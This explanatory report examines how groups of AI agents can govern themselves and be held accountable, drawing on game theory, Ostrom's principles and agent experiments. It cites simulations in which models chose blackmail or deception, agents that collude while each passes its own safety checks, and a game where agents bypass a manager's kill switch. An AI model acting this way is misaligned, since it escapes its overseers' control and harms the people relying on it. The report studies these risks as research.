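# Collective governance among AI agents: whether it can be stable, and what makes agents accountable

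## What governance and accountability mean for groups of AI agents

Collective governance among AI agents means making, applying and changing rules that bind every member of the group. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model uses software tools to act over many steps with little human direction. Companies already use agents to negotiate with suppliers, set prices and write code in projects shared with outsiders, and these agents increasingly deal with other agents. Computer scientists, economists and lawyers have therefore begun to ask whether a group of agents can maintain its own rules, and how to hold a member accountable when nobody controls the whole group.

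Suppose a café company's purchasing agent orders 18 bags of coffee from a roaster's sales agent and pays in advance. Both agents store the delivery date as 03-07-2026. The café expects the coffee on 7 March, but it doesn't arrive, and the roaster's agent replies that delivery is due on 3 July. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, uses a date of this kind to illustrate an honest misunderstanding. Since the café has already paid, it could just as well be a broken promise, in which the seller took an order it could not fill and later chose a convenient reading of the date. If both agents belonged to one company, a manager could read both logs, decide what the order meant and correct whichever agent had it wrong. But the café and the roaster have no common manager, each holds half of the evidence,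 and each can say that its own agent did as it was told.

### How agents work and where they meet

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. The model plans a step, acts through a tool such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result and plans again. Reid and colleagues call a group of agents a multi-agent system if one agent can affect what another does or knows, whether through a message or a shared file. Ten running copies of one program count as ten agents because each works from its own context, which is the instructions and history available to it.

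Agents use standard protocols to reach tools and one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets out how an agent uses a tool. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and more than 150 organisations now support, sets out how one agent hands work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that an agent publishes a "card" at a fixed web address with its name, its skills and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives updates until the task is completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. By design, the agent sending the task cannot see the other agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The agent doing the work describes itself in the card and reports its own tasks as completed, so the café's agent could follow the protocol correctly without learning whether the roaster had any coffee.

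Agents also interact without a protocol when they edit the same code, when they bid in the same market, or when a customer's agent uses a chat window that a company built for people. Many of these interactions are accidental, so a company that believes it runs a single agent may already be part of a group. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 rarely connected agents to each other on purpose, and when Pactum's software negotiated with suppliers for Walmart, the suppliers still had humans negotiating for them.

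### Why one owner's controls do not reassure the others

An agent's owner, the person or organisation that runs it and answers for it, steers it mainly with a prompt (written instructions) and watches it with monitors. Even the owner can't fully rely on the prompt. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which leading models chose blackmail or deception when it served their goal, while acknowledging that they were violating policy. The café can rely on the roaster's prompt even less, because the café cannot read it and the roaster can rewrite it overnight.

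Monitors have a different weakness, because each company keeps its own logs and nothing joins them unless the companies have built a system to do so. The roaster can add a cryptographic signature to its log, but as Reid and colleagues observe, a signature commits the signer to an entry without proving that the event took place. Owners also have reason to tolerate some of the conduct their monitors are meant to detect. When rival sellers' agents keep prices high together, for example, the owners profit at their customers' expense.

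When one party's controls fail, the other party can also be affected. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a firm authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start of negotiations that ran for days, closes a deal above the new limit. The seller acted in good faith, and the buyer cannot undo the purchase alone.

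### One owner, several owners, no owner

Who owns the agents in a group changes what any finding about that group means.

An owner who runs every agent in a system can read every log, change every prompt and stop the whole system. The agents may make rules for themselves, but those rules last only as long as the owner allows.

When a group's agents have several owners, each owner controls only its own agents. The owners may have agreed on nothing, or they may have accepted common terms, as sellers in an online marketplace do, in which case the marketplace can suspend an offender.

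An ownerless agent keeps running with no person or organisation controlling it or accountable for it. Rules that rely on suing someone or asking someone to switch the agent off therefore cannot work.

Reid and colleagues similarly divide the field into singular governance, federated governance and open environments, but they sort by shared rules rather than ownership. Their open environments include agents whose owners are easy to find but haven't agreed on rules with the other parties. Lacking shared rules is a separate problem from having nobody answerable for an agent, because new marketplace terms can fix only the lack of rules.

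In most experiments, one owner runs all the agents and imitates other ownership arrangements by giving them rival goals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) is typical. Anthropic tested its own Claude models, and it expects agents in the wild to vary more in their behavior because they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claudes. Rival instructions are easy to reproduce, but laboratory runs usually leave out other things that real owners do, such as hiding logs, rewriting prompts when they are losing, withdrawing and hiring lawyers.

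### The parts of governance

Governing a group involves five tasks: making rules, monitoring conduct, judging cases, enforcing the judgments and amending the rules. Pierucci and colleagues propose a scheme that includes much of this, with explicit norms, monitoring while the agents run, rewards and sanctions, and designated enforcers. They would set it out in a "governance graph", which specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how to record and review the evidence.

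Suppose the café and the roaster had met in a marketplace that did all five. A rule would specify how to write dates. A monitor would notice that no coffee had come, and a judge would decide which reading of the order held. The marketplace could enforce its rules by prevention or deterrence. Prevention blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect. For example, a mediator, a neutral party that carries out the exchange for both sides, could hold the café's money until the coffee arrived. Deterrence punishes the action afterwards, so that it is unprofitable. If the date rule turned out to be ambiguous, the marketplace would amend it to keep the same dispute from recurring with the next order.

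Different parties can do different jobs. For example, agents may vote on a rule that a human-run company then enforces. A report that agents "governed themselves" therefore does not show which of the five jobs they did.

### The parts of accountability

Accountability has no settled meaning. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 different conceptions of it. Cranefield and Oren do find a common core, in which one party gives an account of its conduct and another questions and assesses it, then decides whether to impose a sanction. Remedies can include fixing the failure, paying compensation and changing procedures to prevent it from happening again.

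Scholars developed these ideas for people. Cranefield and Oren recount that elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year, and failure could end in exile or death. Those officials could not change identity between assemblies, but with AI agents we can't assume we know who acted or what happened, so accountability also requires identity and a record. Accountability here means that others can trace an act to an agent and judge it against a rule, and that someone able to change the behaviour then faces a consequence. In the coffee order, any of these steps can fail.

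The café first needs to know who made the promise. The card names a company, but the roaster's agent may have passed the order to a second agent, created for the job and gone an hour later. A corporation must register a subsidiary, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent can create further agents with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each one acts. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an action to the human behind it, from "thick" identity, which distinguishes one agent from another. Thin identity would give the café someone to sue, but the café needs thick identity to know which agent to avoid next time.

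If the identity is certain but the record is missing, each side produces its own log, and an outsider has to choose between two accounts. A public record that every party can read and nobody can alter unnoticed would establish what the agents sent each other, but not what "03-07" meant.

That requires a verdict, a decision on whether a given agent broke a given rule. Without an agreed date format, there is no rule to apply, and if there is no agreed judge, each owner will decide in its own favor. Even a neutral judge may fail to convince the loser. A verdict is checkable if a party who distrusts the judge can test it from the evidence.

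A verdict against the roaster's agent achieves little if it has no consequences. Anthropic writes that agents enter the market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports that US law cannot currently hold the agent itself responsible. A legal penalty therefore has to fall on a person or a company, and it has to be the right one. Fining an owner who can rewrite the prompt may improve the next delivery, but fining a shopkeeper who rents the agent and cannot alter it will not, at least until the shopkeeper changes supplier.

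Verifiable identities and auditable logs for agents are immature technologies. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to tell whether they would work at scale. By August 2026 Reid and colleagues considered the standards for digital credentials mature, but found no widely trusted body that issued such credentials to agents.

### Stable governance and good governance

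Governance is stable when it keeps working while members break rules, leave, join or face scarcity. This definition covers only endurance, so governance that harms outsiders can also be stable. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) imagines purchasing agents for several buyers that agree to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. Such a ring would have a clear rule and could watch for members who overpaid and exclude them, so it might last for years at the suppliers' expense. Pierucci and colleagues argue that agents can drift into collusion as a group even when each one passes its own safety checks.

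A panel of reviewing agents that approves every request is stable as well. It has no disputes and no expulsions, and it protects nobody.

A claim that a group is stable depends heavily on how stability is measured. A cartel will rank near the top if groups are scored by joint profit, and a panel that approves everything will do well if the score is based on how few conflicts occur. A group's breakdown can even benefit others, as when one member of a buyers' cartel breaks the agreement and suppliers gain.

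### How an agent differs from a human member

Human institutions assume that a member has one body and one past. An agent's owner can copy, reset, re-prompt or rename it, often easily, and each of these actions undermines something that institutions rely on.

Copying defeats any process that relies on counting agents. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that registers four identities and uses three of them to praise the fourth, so that a buyer who checks the fourth's reputation sees a well-reviewed seller. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Resetting an agent erases its memory of a punishment, so any lesson survives only if the owner preserves it. Re-prompting is harder to spot because the agent's conduct changes while its name and track record stay the same. For example, a roaster's agent can keep its record of a thousand honest deliveries after receiving new instructions.

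Reputation is a weaker restraint on an agent that can change its name. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses the case where an agent, or whoever controls it, can sacrifice a good name for a quick gain and return under a new one. Suppose the roaster's good name is worth 100 in future profit and keeping the café's money is worth 60. If cheating ends the business, the roaster earns more by being honest. But if a new name costs 5 and will earn 70, cheating brings 60 + 70 − 5 = 125, and reputation alone no longer restrains the roaster. People face what *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls "identity friction", because changing their biometrics and social ties is difficult and costly. The nearest human parallel is the "phoenix company", which closes to escape its liabilities and reopens under another name.

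Scholars disagree about whether anyone can punish an AI agent. Reid and colleagues hold that an AI cannot be sanctioned, and that dismissal and liability do not deter it. Arbel and colleagues argue that an agent pursuing a goal needs money and computing power, so a penalty that takes these away gives it a reason to comply, whether or not it feels anything. The two positions are closer than they look, because Arbel and colleagues' argument depends on a new kind of legal entity through which agents could hold property. Until the law creates one, the owner remains the practical target for penalties.

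Some of the differences between AI agents and people make agents easier to govern. An owner can log every step an agent takes and test it on known cases before it trades, which no employer can do with a person. A thousand copies of an agent can share the same flaw, but because they are alike, one fix can repair them all.

### The kinds of evidence

No single method covers the whole question. The evidence mainly divides into controlled studies in which all the agents have one owner, and uncontrolled events in which the agents have different, real owners.

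| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which rules would hold if agents responded to incentives as the model assumes | Whether actual AI models respond that way |
| Controlled games | How particular models react when one condition changes, over repeated runs | Stakes are make-believe, and one owner usually runs every player |
| Simulated societies | Whether agents use the power to make laws when they have it | So much happens at once that causes are hard to isolate |
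| Large-group tests | Effects that appear only with many agents | The members are often copies of one model |
| Real incidents | What happens with real owners and real losses | How often it happens, since Reid and colleagues find that firms seldom publish their failures |
| Tests of public records | Whether a log or a sanction changes conduct or exposes a breach | Whether rival owners would agree to use it |
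| Technical and legal designs | What a complete chain from act to consequence would require | Whether it works outside the design |

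## What theory predicts about agents that must govern themselves

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives exact conditions under which selfish agents will keep an agreement that nobody enforces. Much of it starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by acting selfishly, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate.

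Suppose the café's agent and the roaster's agent trade repeatedly. In each round, each agent can cooperate, by paying or shipping as agreed, or defect, by taking the selfish option. If both cooperate, each earns 3 (R). If both defect, each earns 1 (P). An agent that defects while the other cooperates earns 5 (T, for temptation), and the other earns 0. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other agent does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

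### When repetition is enough

Repetition can make honesty pay. Let d, the discount factor, be the weight an agent gives to the next round's earnings compared with this round's. For an agent that cares only about its total earnings, d is the chance that there will be another round. Now suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects forever. An agent that stays honest can expect

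R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

An agent that cheats collects T once and P in every later round:

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP/(1 − d)

Honesty is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second, which simplifies to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5, so the trade can survive without an enforcer if there is at least an even chance of another order.

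This makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, meaning neither can gain by changing its own behavior alone. The same inequality determines whether a ring of buyers can hold suppliers' prices down.

The punishment for defection leaves both agents earning 1 per round instead of 3. If they can talk, they have a reason to resume cooperating, and an agent that expects to be forgiven has little reason to fear the punishment. If they never forgive, a mistake such as a misread delivery date ends the trade permanently.

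### When a cheat can return under a new name

The calculation also assumes that the victim knows whom to punish. Suppose instead that the other members recognize a defector with probability q, and that an unrecognized defector starts afresh as a trusted member. Its future is then worth P/(1 − d) if they recognize it and R/(1 − d) if they don't, so cheating once brings

T + d[qP + (1 − q)R]/(1 − d)

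Compared with honesty, the cheat gains T − R now and can expect to lose dq(R − P)/(1 − d) later. Cooperation therefore needs

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)/(d(R − P))

At d = 0.6, the group must recognize a defector at least two times in three to sustain cooperation. If it recognizes only one in two, cheating once is worth 8 and staying honest is worth 7.5, so agents that would have cooperated under fixed names now cheat. Longer relationships lower the threshold, to one time in nine at d = 0.9. But if new names are free and nobody can link them to old ones, the chance of recognition, q, is zero, and agents will cheat however patient they are.

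A group can respond by trusting newcomers less. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how much cooperation is lost as a result. In the model, members meet at random, anyone can look up the history of a name, and in each round a fixed share of members leaves and the same number arrives. When names are free, everyone could threaten to defect forever after any defection by anyone. This would sustain full cooperation, but only until the first mistake, which in a large group comes almost at once. A more robust arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating while established members sometimes defect against them. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a new buyer's check to clear but ship to a known buyer immediately. The prospect of being treated as a newcomer again deters members from cheating and then changing their names.

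Friedman and Resnick proved that in large groups where mistakes happen, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one with dues for newcomers. If a tenth of the members leave each round, the group loses about 5 percent of what full cooperation would yield under this system. The loss approaches 18 percent as turnover nears 30 percent, the highest rate their proof covers. A group of AI agents that each exist for a single job has turnover close to 100 percent. Its members have so little future to lose that even fixed names would not sustain cooperation unless the names belonged to something longer-lived, such as the agents' owners.

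Charging for names also works in principle. With the café's payoffs and d = 0.6, any fee above 3.33 removes the gain from cheating, because the cheat gains 2 now and pays the fee one round later, when it counts for 0.6 of its size. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter rich members can keep poor ones out. They preferred an identifier that each person can get only once per community. The applicant seals a new pseudonym in an envelope with carbon paper. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, confirms that they have not applied before, and signs the outside. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the pseudonym, which the intermediary never sees. Encryption can do this electronically. For AI agents, the intermediary would have to issue identifiers per owner, not per agent.

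Recognizing a member helps little unless its record describes what happened. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) found in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* that records support more kinds of behavior when an entry can depend on what both parties did. If an entry records only the member's own action, an agent that refused to ship to a known cheat looks the same as one that cheated an honest buyer.

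### How large a punishment has to be

Losing future trade is one penalty among many. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, set out a general condition, assuming that a person commits an offense when its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. If p is the probability of punishment, f its size and G the gain from the offense, then for an offender who is neutral about risk, deterrence requires

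p × f > G

*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, which deters as much as a certain loss of $100. If the roaster can gain 60 by keeping the café's money, and a marketplace catches one such case in four, the fine must exceed 240 to deter this. The recognition rule has the same form. At d = 0.6, a recognized cheat loses future trade worth 3, so a two-thirds chance of being recognized means an expected loss of 2, which cancels the gain of 2.

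Raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a marketplace can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. This works only up to what the offender has to lose, a limit that agents soon reach. If the marketplace can take only a deposit of 100, a fine of 240 works as a fine of 100, and the marketplace must catch more than 60 percent of cases to deter the offense. Stigler added that penalties need to rise with the seriousness of the offense, because a thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000.

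He also observed that convicting the innocent encourages crime. Suppose the marketplace fines cheats 25 percent of the time but also fines honest sellers 10 percent of the time, because its judge misreads ambiguous orders. Cheating then raises the chance of a fine by only 15 percentage points, and the fine needed to deter it rises from 240 to 400. Unreliable verdicts therefore weaken deterrence even if the judge is willing to punish.

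### Who pays to punish

Becker's condition assumes an enforcer. In a group without one, members must do the punishing themselves, which creates a second dilemma. Suppose a dishonest seller costs each of ten buyers $10 a month, and gathering the evidence to expel the seller would cost one buyer $30. The group would save $100 in the first month, but the buyer who acted would save only $10, so each waits for another to do it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) reports that AI agents in a simulated market also left costly punishment to others. Punishers also risk retaliation. Friedman and Resnick recount that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback when sellers deserved it, apparently because users feared getting the same in return.

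A group can fine members who fail to punish cheats, but then someone has to impose those fines. Refusing to trade with a cheat avoids this problem because it protects the agent that refuses, but it works only if that agent has other partners. The group can instead pay an enforcer, which then needs a reason to do its job well. Stigler complained that the US Federal Trade Commission justified its 1966 budget by reporting that it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases, because nobody could tell from those figures whether it was enforcing the right amount. Software can make routine enforcement easier, for instance by taking a seller's deposit automatically when a delivery fails, but the members still have to agree on who holds the deposit and who decides whether a delivery failed.

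### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

Human groups sometimes solve this second dilemma. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom examined fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed themselves, in some cases for centuries, and identified eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. These features are patterns from case studies, not theorems, and the people in those cases usually lived near one another and expected to stay.

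| Ostrom's principle | How it fits AI agents |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | The resource is easy to define, but membership is not if one owner can enter as many agents |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Transfers well: a limit on a shared server can change with the load |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | Transfers if votes go to owners or verified members, since copies could otherwise outvote everyone |
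| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Logging is cheap, but a monitor may not see an agent's effort or instructions |
| Sanctions that start small and grow | Assumes that the offender keeps its identity, and that it or its owner remembers |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Transfers if both sides accept the judge and the evidence |
| Outside authorities respect the group's right to organize | Depends on the law, which deals with owners and may forbid some agreements, such as price-fixing |
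| Smaller groups nested within larger ones | Transfers if each layer can identify who answers for the layer below |

Small first penalties look weak by Becker's condition. They can work among neighbors because a token fine warns the offender that others are watching, and the offender will meet those others again. Schneier, in *One-Shot vs. Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes the same point about reputation, ostracism and shaming, which all depend on the offender reappearing. An AI agent can produce an apology, but there is no reason to assume that it loses anything by apologizing. If a reset has erased the agent's memory of a warning, the group's record can replace it, and an owner can care about reputation even if the agent does not. Graduated sanctions are therefore workable for agents with stable owners and doubtful for agents without them.

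Monitoring may transfer better. In some of the irrigation systems Ostrom described, farmers took water in turns. The farmer waiting for the next turn had a reason to check that the current one stopped on time, so nobody had to volunteer as a guard. A protocol for agents could copy this by having each agent confirm what it received before the next step begins, though that would reveal only what the receiving agent can observe.

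### What contracts cannot reach

Groups can also change the game itself. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that does this. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes it as game theory run in reverse, because the designer picks the outcome first and then looks for rules that lead selfish agents to it. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperation among AI models, includes one such rule, a contract in which players commit to share their gains with a partner that cooperates. Suppose the café and the roaster each promise to pay 2.5 whenever the other cooperates, and somebody enforces the promise. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still earns 3. An agent that cheats a cooperating partner now keeps only 2.5 of its 5, and the partner gets 2.5 instead of 0, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

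That solution works only if the enforcer can tell whether an agent cooperated. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when it can't. The paper draws on the economics of incomplete contracts, which are agreements that cannot cover every relevant circumstance. In its model, a contract sorts all possible situations into groups and must apply one rule to each group, which causes problems when situations in the same group call for different actions. For example, two agents may both deliver software on time, though one tested it thoroughly and the other hardly at all. If the contract can depend only on delivery, both are paid the same.

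*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, by Huang and colleagues, proves that selfish agents fall short of the best joint outcome on average, whatever fines, bonuses or restrictions their contract contains. The theorem makes a strong assumption that, under every available mechanism, the best joint action is not an equilibrium in some situations that occur with positive probability. The loss follows from this assumption in a few lines, so the dispute is over how often the assumption holds. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption fails if contracts can cover everything, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they regard complete contracts as unrealistic. They first wrote that "no realistic mechanism" could remove the loss, but the abstract listed by the machine-learning conference ICML makes the more modest claim that "no common mechanism" could.

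Pierucci and colleagues are more optimistic about rules, arguing that monitoring and sanctions can change payoffs so that complying is an agent's best response across contexts. Both positions can be right, because they concern different conduct. Sanctions can stop the roaster from keeping the café's money, since anyone can verify whether it did, but they can't easily make its agent search hard for the best beans.

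Huang and colleagues address this problem by changing what agents want. A prosocial agent in their model maximizes its own payoff plus λ times the group's total, where λ measures how much it cares about the group. In the café's game, cheating an honest partner raises an agent's own payoff from 3 to 5 but lowers the total from 6 to 5, so cooperating is at least as good once λ reaches 2. Nobody has to observe the agents to enforce a contract, because each agent knows how hard it worked. With a large enough λ, the best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium, although it may not be the only one.

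A defector can exploit an agent with λ of 2 under the same payoffs. When the partner defects, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff from 1 to 0 but raises the total from 2 to 5, so the agent keeps cooperating and earns nothing every round. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can make a prosocial group collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect one another's code before working together, but rival owners may not want to allow this.

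They also tested five AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in one-shot games where code enforced the contracts and part of each agent's effort was hidden. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents told to maximize their own payoff averaged 39 on an efficiency scale where 100 is the best joint outcome, while agents told to maximize the group's payoff averaged almost 100. Without hidden effort, the gap shrank from about 60 points to a statistically insignificant 16. This matches the theorem's prediction, but the agents were prosocial because of a prompt, which an owner can delete. When Huang and colleagues estimated λ from the models' play without such instructions, the estimates for four of the five were at or near zero.

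### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Agents that behave well individually may also fail to behave well as a group. An agent is corrigible if it lets a human approve, correct or stop it. In the off-switch game, a standard model of corrigibility, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. An agent that isn't sure its plan is good has a reason to wait, since the human will probably approve a good plan and block a bad one. If the agent is very confident, or thinks the human chooses badly, it prefers to act.

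*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the model to two agents with one overseer. In its main example, each agent runs one advertising campaign for the same firm. Each can either launch its campaign, overriding the manager's kill switch, or ask the manager first. Each expects its own campaign to make 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget 40/60 between them. When the other agent is switched off, each prefers to ask, because it expects 0.49 from asking and 0.48 from launching. When both are switched on, they estimate the firm's profit as follows, with the first agent's estimate given first.

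| | Second agent launches | Second agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| First agent asks | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If the second agent asks, the first expects slightly more from launching (0.41) than from asking (0.39), so it launches. The second agent then does better by launching too (0.10 against 0.03). Both bypass the manager, although both think it would have been better if both had asked. Each avoids asking because the manager might then run only the other campaign.

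Agrawal and colleagues chose agents for this example that are only just willing to wait even when alone, so their general results are more informative. If the value of two actions together is simply the sum of their separate values, agents that are corrigible alone remain so in a group of any size. Small departures from that sum can make them stop being corrigible. With the level of uncertainty in the example, an agent waits as long as it expects its action to add no more than 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 will wait when alone, but if running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, launching alongside the other agent adds 0.55 and it no longer waits. The proof shows that such failures exist, and Agrawal and colleagues report finding them under many other ways of combining the two values.

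The model has one human and two agents that choose at the same time without communicating. Each agent's beliefs are fixed and known to the other. Real agents could communicate, but whether that would help depends on the payoffs. In an example from an earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues, two nations' AI systems detect a cyberattack. Each nation gets 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one system acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. A believable promise to wait would be enough in this case, because a nation that broke it would get 4 instead of 6. In the advertising example, the first agent would break its promise, so the firm would need a kill switch that its agents cannot override.

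### Whether AI models follow the incentives

These results all concern agents that choose the larger payoff. An AI model's choices come from its training and its prompt, and may depend on a rule's wording as much as on its payoffs. In Huang and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma with hidden effort, models with no instruction to be selfish or prosocial averaged 9 out of 100 without a contract, and 89 when they could first agree on a contract that they knew nobody would enforce. Standard theory predicts that such a promise changes nothing in a game played once. Models told to maximize their own payoff behaved much more as the theory predicts, averaging only 10.

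Models can also fall short of the best outcome that theory allows. In a fishing game where the agents could have written an ideal quota, selfish groups with enforced contracts set catch limits too low and rarely revised them. Their fish stocks lasted longer than those of groups without contracts, but they used the resource less efficiently.

More information can also make results worse. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports *CoopEval* scores on a scale where universal defection is close to zero. Models scored 0.321 when they saw a partner's recent conduct, but 0.227 when they could also trace how the partner's former partners had behaved. Clark and colleagues' result would suggest the reverse, since the longer history helps to tell a justified refusal from a betrayal. Contracts scored highest in *CoopEval*, at 0.801, yet in Ng and Shen's market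 they did slightly worse than no mechanism. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, with one model, so the discrepancy may be partly chance. They attribute it mainly to factors missing from the formulas: agents refused to sign contracts or broke them, and the procedure gave honest traders extra steps and little in return.

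## Experiments with shared resources and simulated markets

Researchers have built the dilemmas of game theory into small simulated worlds and let AI models play them. In one early test, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) placed five agents running the same model beside a simulated lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately chose how much to catch, saw what the others had caught and could then talk. The remaining fish doubled at the end of the month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. The agents could take 10 tons each a month indefinitely, because the 50 tons they left would grow back to 100. The fishery collapsed if fewer than 5 tons remained.

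Piatti and colleagues called the simulation GovSim and tested 15 models on the fishery and two mathematically equivalent problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. In 43 of the 45 combinations of model and scenario, the agents exhausted the resource before the 12 months were over in at least some runs. The two exceptions were GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the fishery. GPT-4's agents caught 91 percent of what the lake could have yielded over the year, while GPT-4o's caught only 59 percent.

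Many groups failed before they negotiated anything. Agents running Llama-3-70B took 20 tons each in the first month, which emptied the lake before their first conversation. When Piatti and colleagues warned each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount, groups survived four months longer on average. Much of the failure therefore came from agents not working out the combined effect of their catches. Talking helped the stronger models, which overused the resource about 22 percent more without it. Discussion also seems to have restrained a greedy newcomer that joined four GPT-4 agents after three months. The newcomer caught a great deal at first, then cut back after the others discussed it, although nobody could fine or expel it.

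Later models have done better. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, ranked DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o among the best performers in the fishery. GPT-4o-mini agents did poorly by themselves but could pick up more sustainable habits in groups that included DeepSeek-V3. van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, found that models trained for reasoning outperformed general-purpose models of similar size. GovSim's 43 failures thus reflect the models of early 2024. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let agents in the GovSim fishery write their own laws.

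### Reasoning and free-riding

In the fishery, an agent that thinks ahead can see that overfishing will soon hurt it too. In a public goods game, where players decide how much of their own money to put into a common pool, careful calculation can instead discourage cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven agents play such a game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally. With all seven in one group, an agent got back only 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) for each token it contributed. Yet if everyone contributed all 20 tokens, each got back 32.

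Each round, the agents also chose between two groups, only one of which let members spend tokens on rewards and punishments. A reward cost 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 and took 3 from the recipient. The agents could not talk, and the game changed their visible names every round, so they could not build reputations or track a particular free-rider.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
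|---|---|---|
| People, in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Every reasoning model contributed less than every model of the older kind, but o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more. At the high setting, its contributions would have raised earnings from 40 tokens per round, which agents get if nobody contributes, to about 47.5 without punishments. The agents earned only 37 because punishments destroyed more than the contributions had created. That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run, while the other models had five runs each.

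Newer evidence suggests that reasoning no longer separates the models that defect from those that cooperate. In the one-shot games of *CoopEval*, recent models defected almost always, whether or not they reasoned first, and only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games. *CoopEval* also told every model to maximize its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explained the rules without giving the agents a goal. Some of the older models' cooperation may therefore have been a default that disappears once an owner asks for profit.

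### Four ways to make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* then tested which mechanisms could make selfish models cooperate. It used six model set-ups, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus at the other's expense, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest while the other decides whether to share the returns. The benchmark covered more than 50,000 decisions, scored on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). Without a mechanism, the models averaged 0.07.

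Repetition with the same partner raised the average to 0.59. There was always an 80 percent chance of another round, and with *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma payoffs, full cooperation in theory requires only a 50 percent chance, but the models often failed to reach it. Reputation, in which partners changed every round and could see one another's past conduct, did much worse. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history, which is the opposite of what a reputation system needs.

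Mediation scored 0.70. Each model proposed a rule for a mediator, the models voted on the proposals, and each player then chose whether to let the mediator play for it. Under a good rule, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. This makes delegating safe, and no player gains by refusing to delegate. Some weaker models still failed to delegate, which lowered the average.

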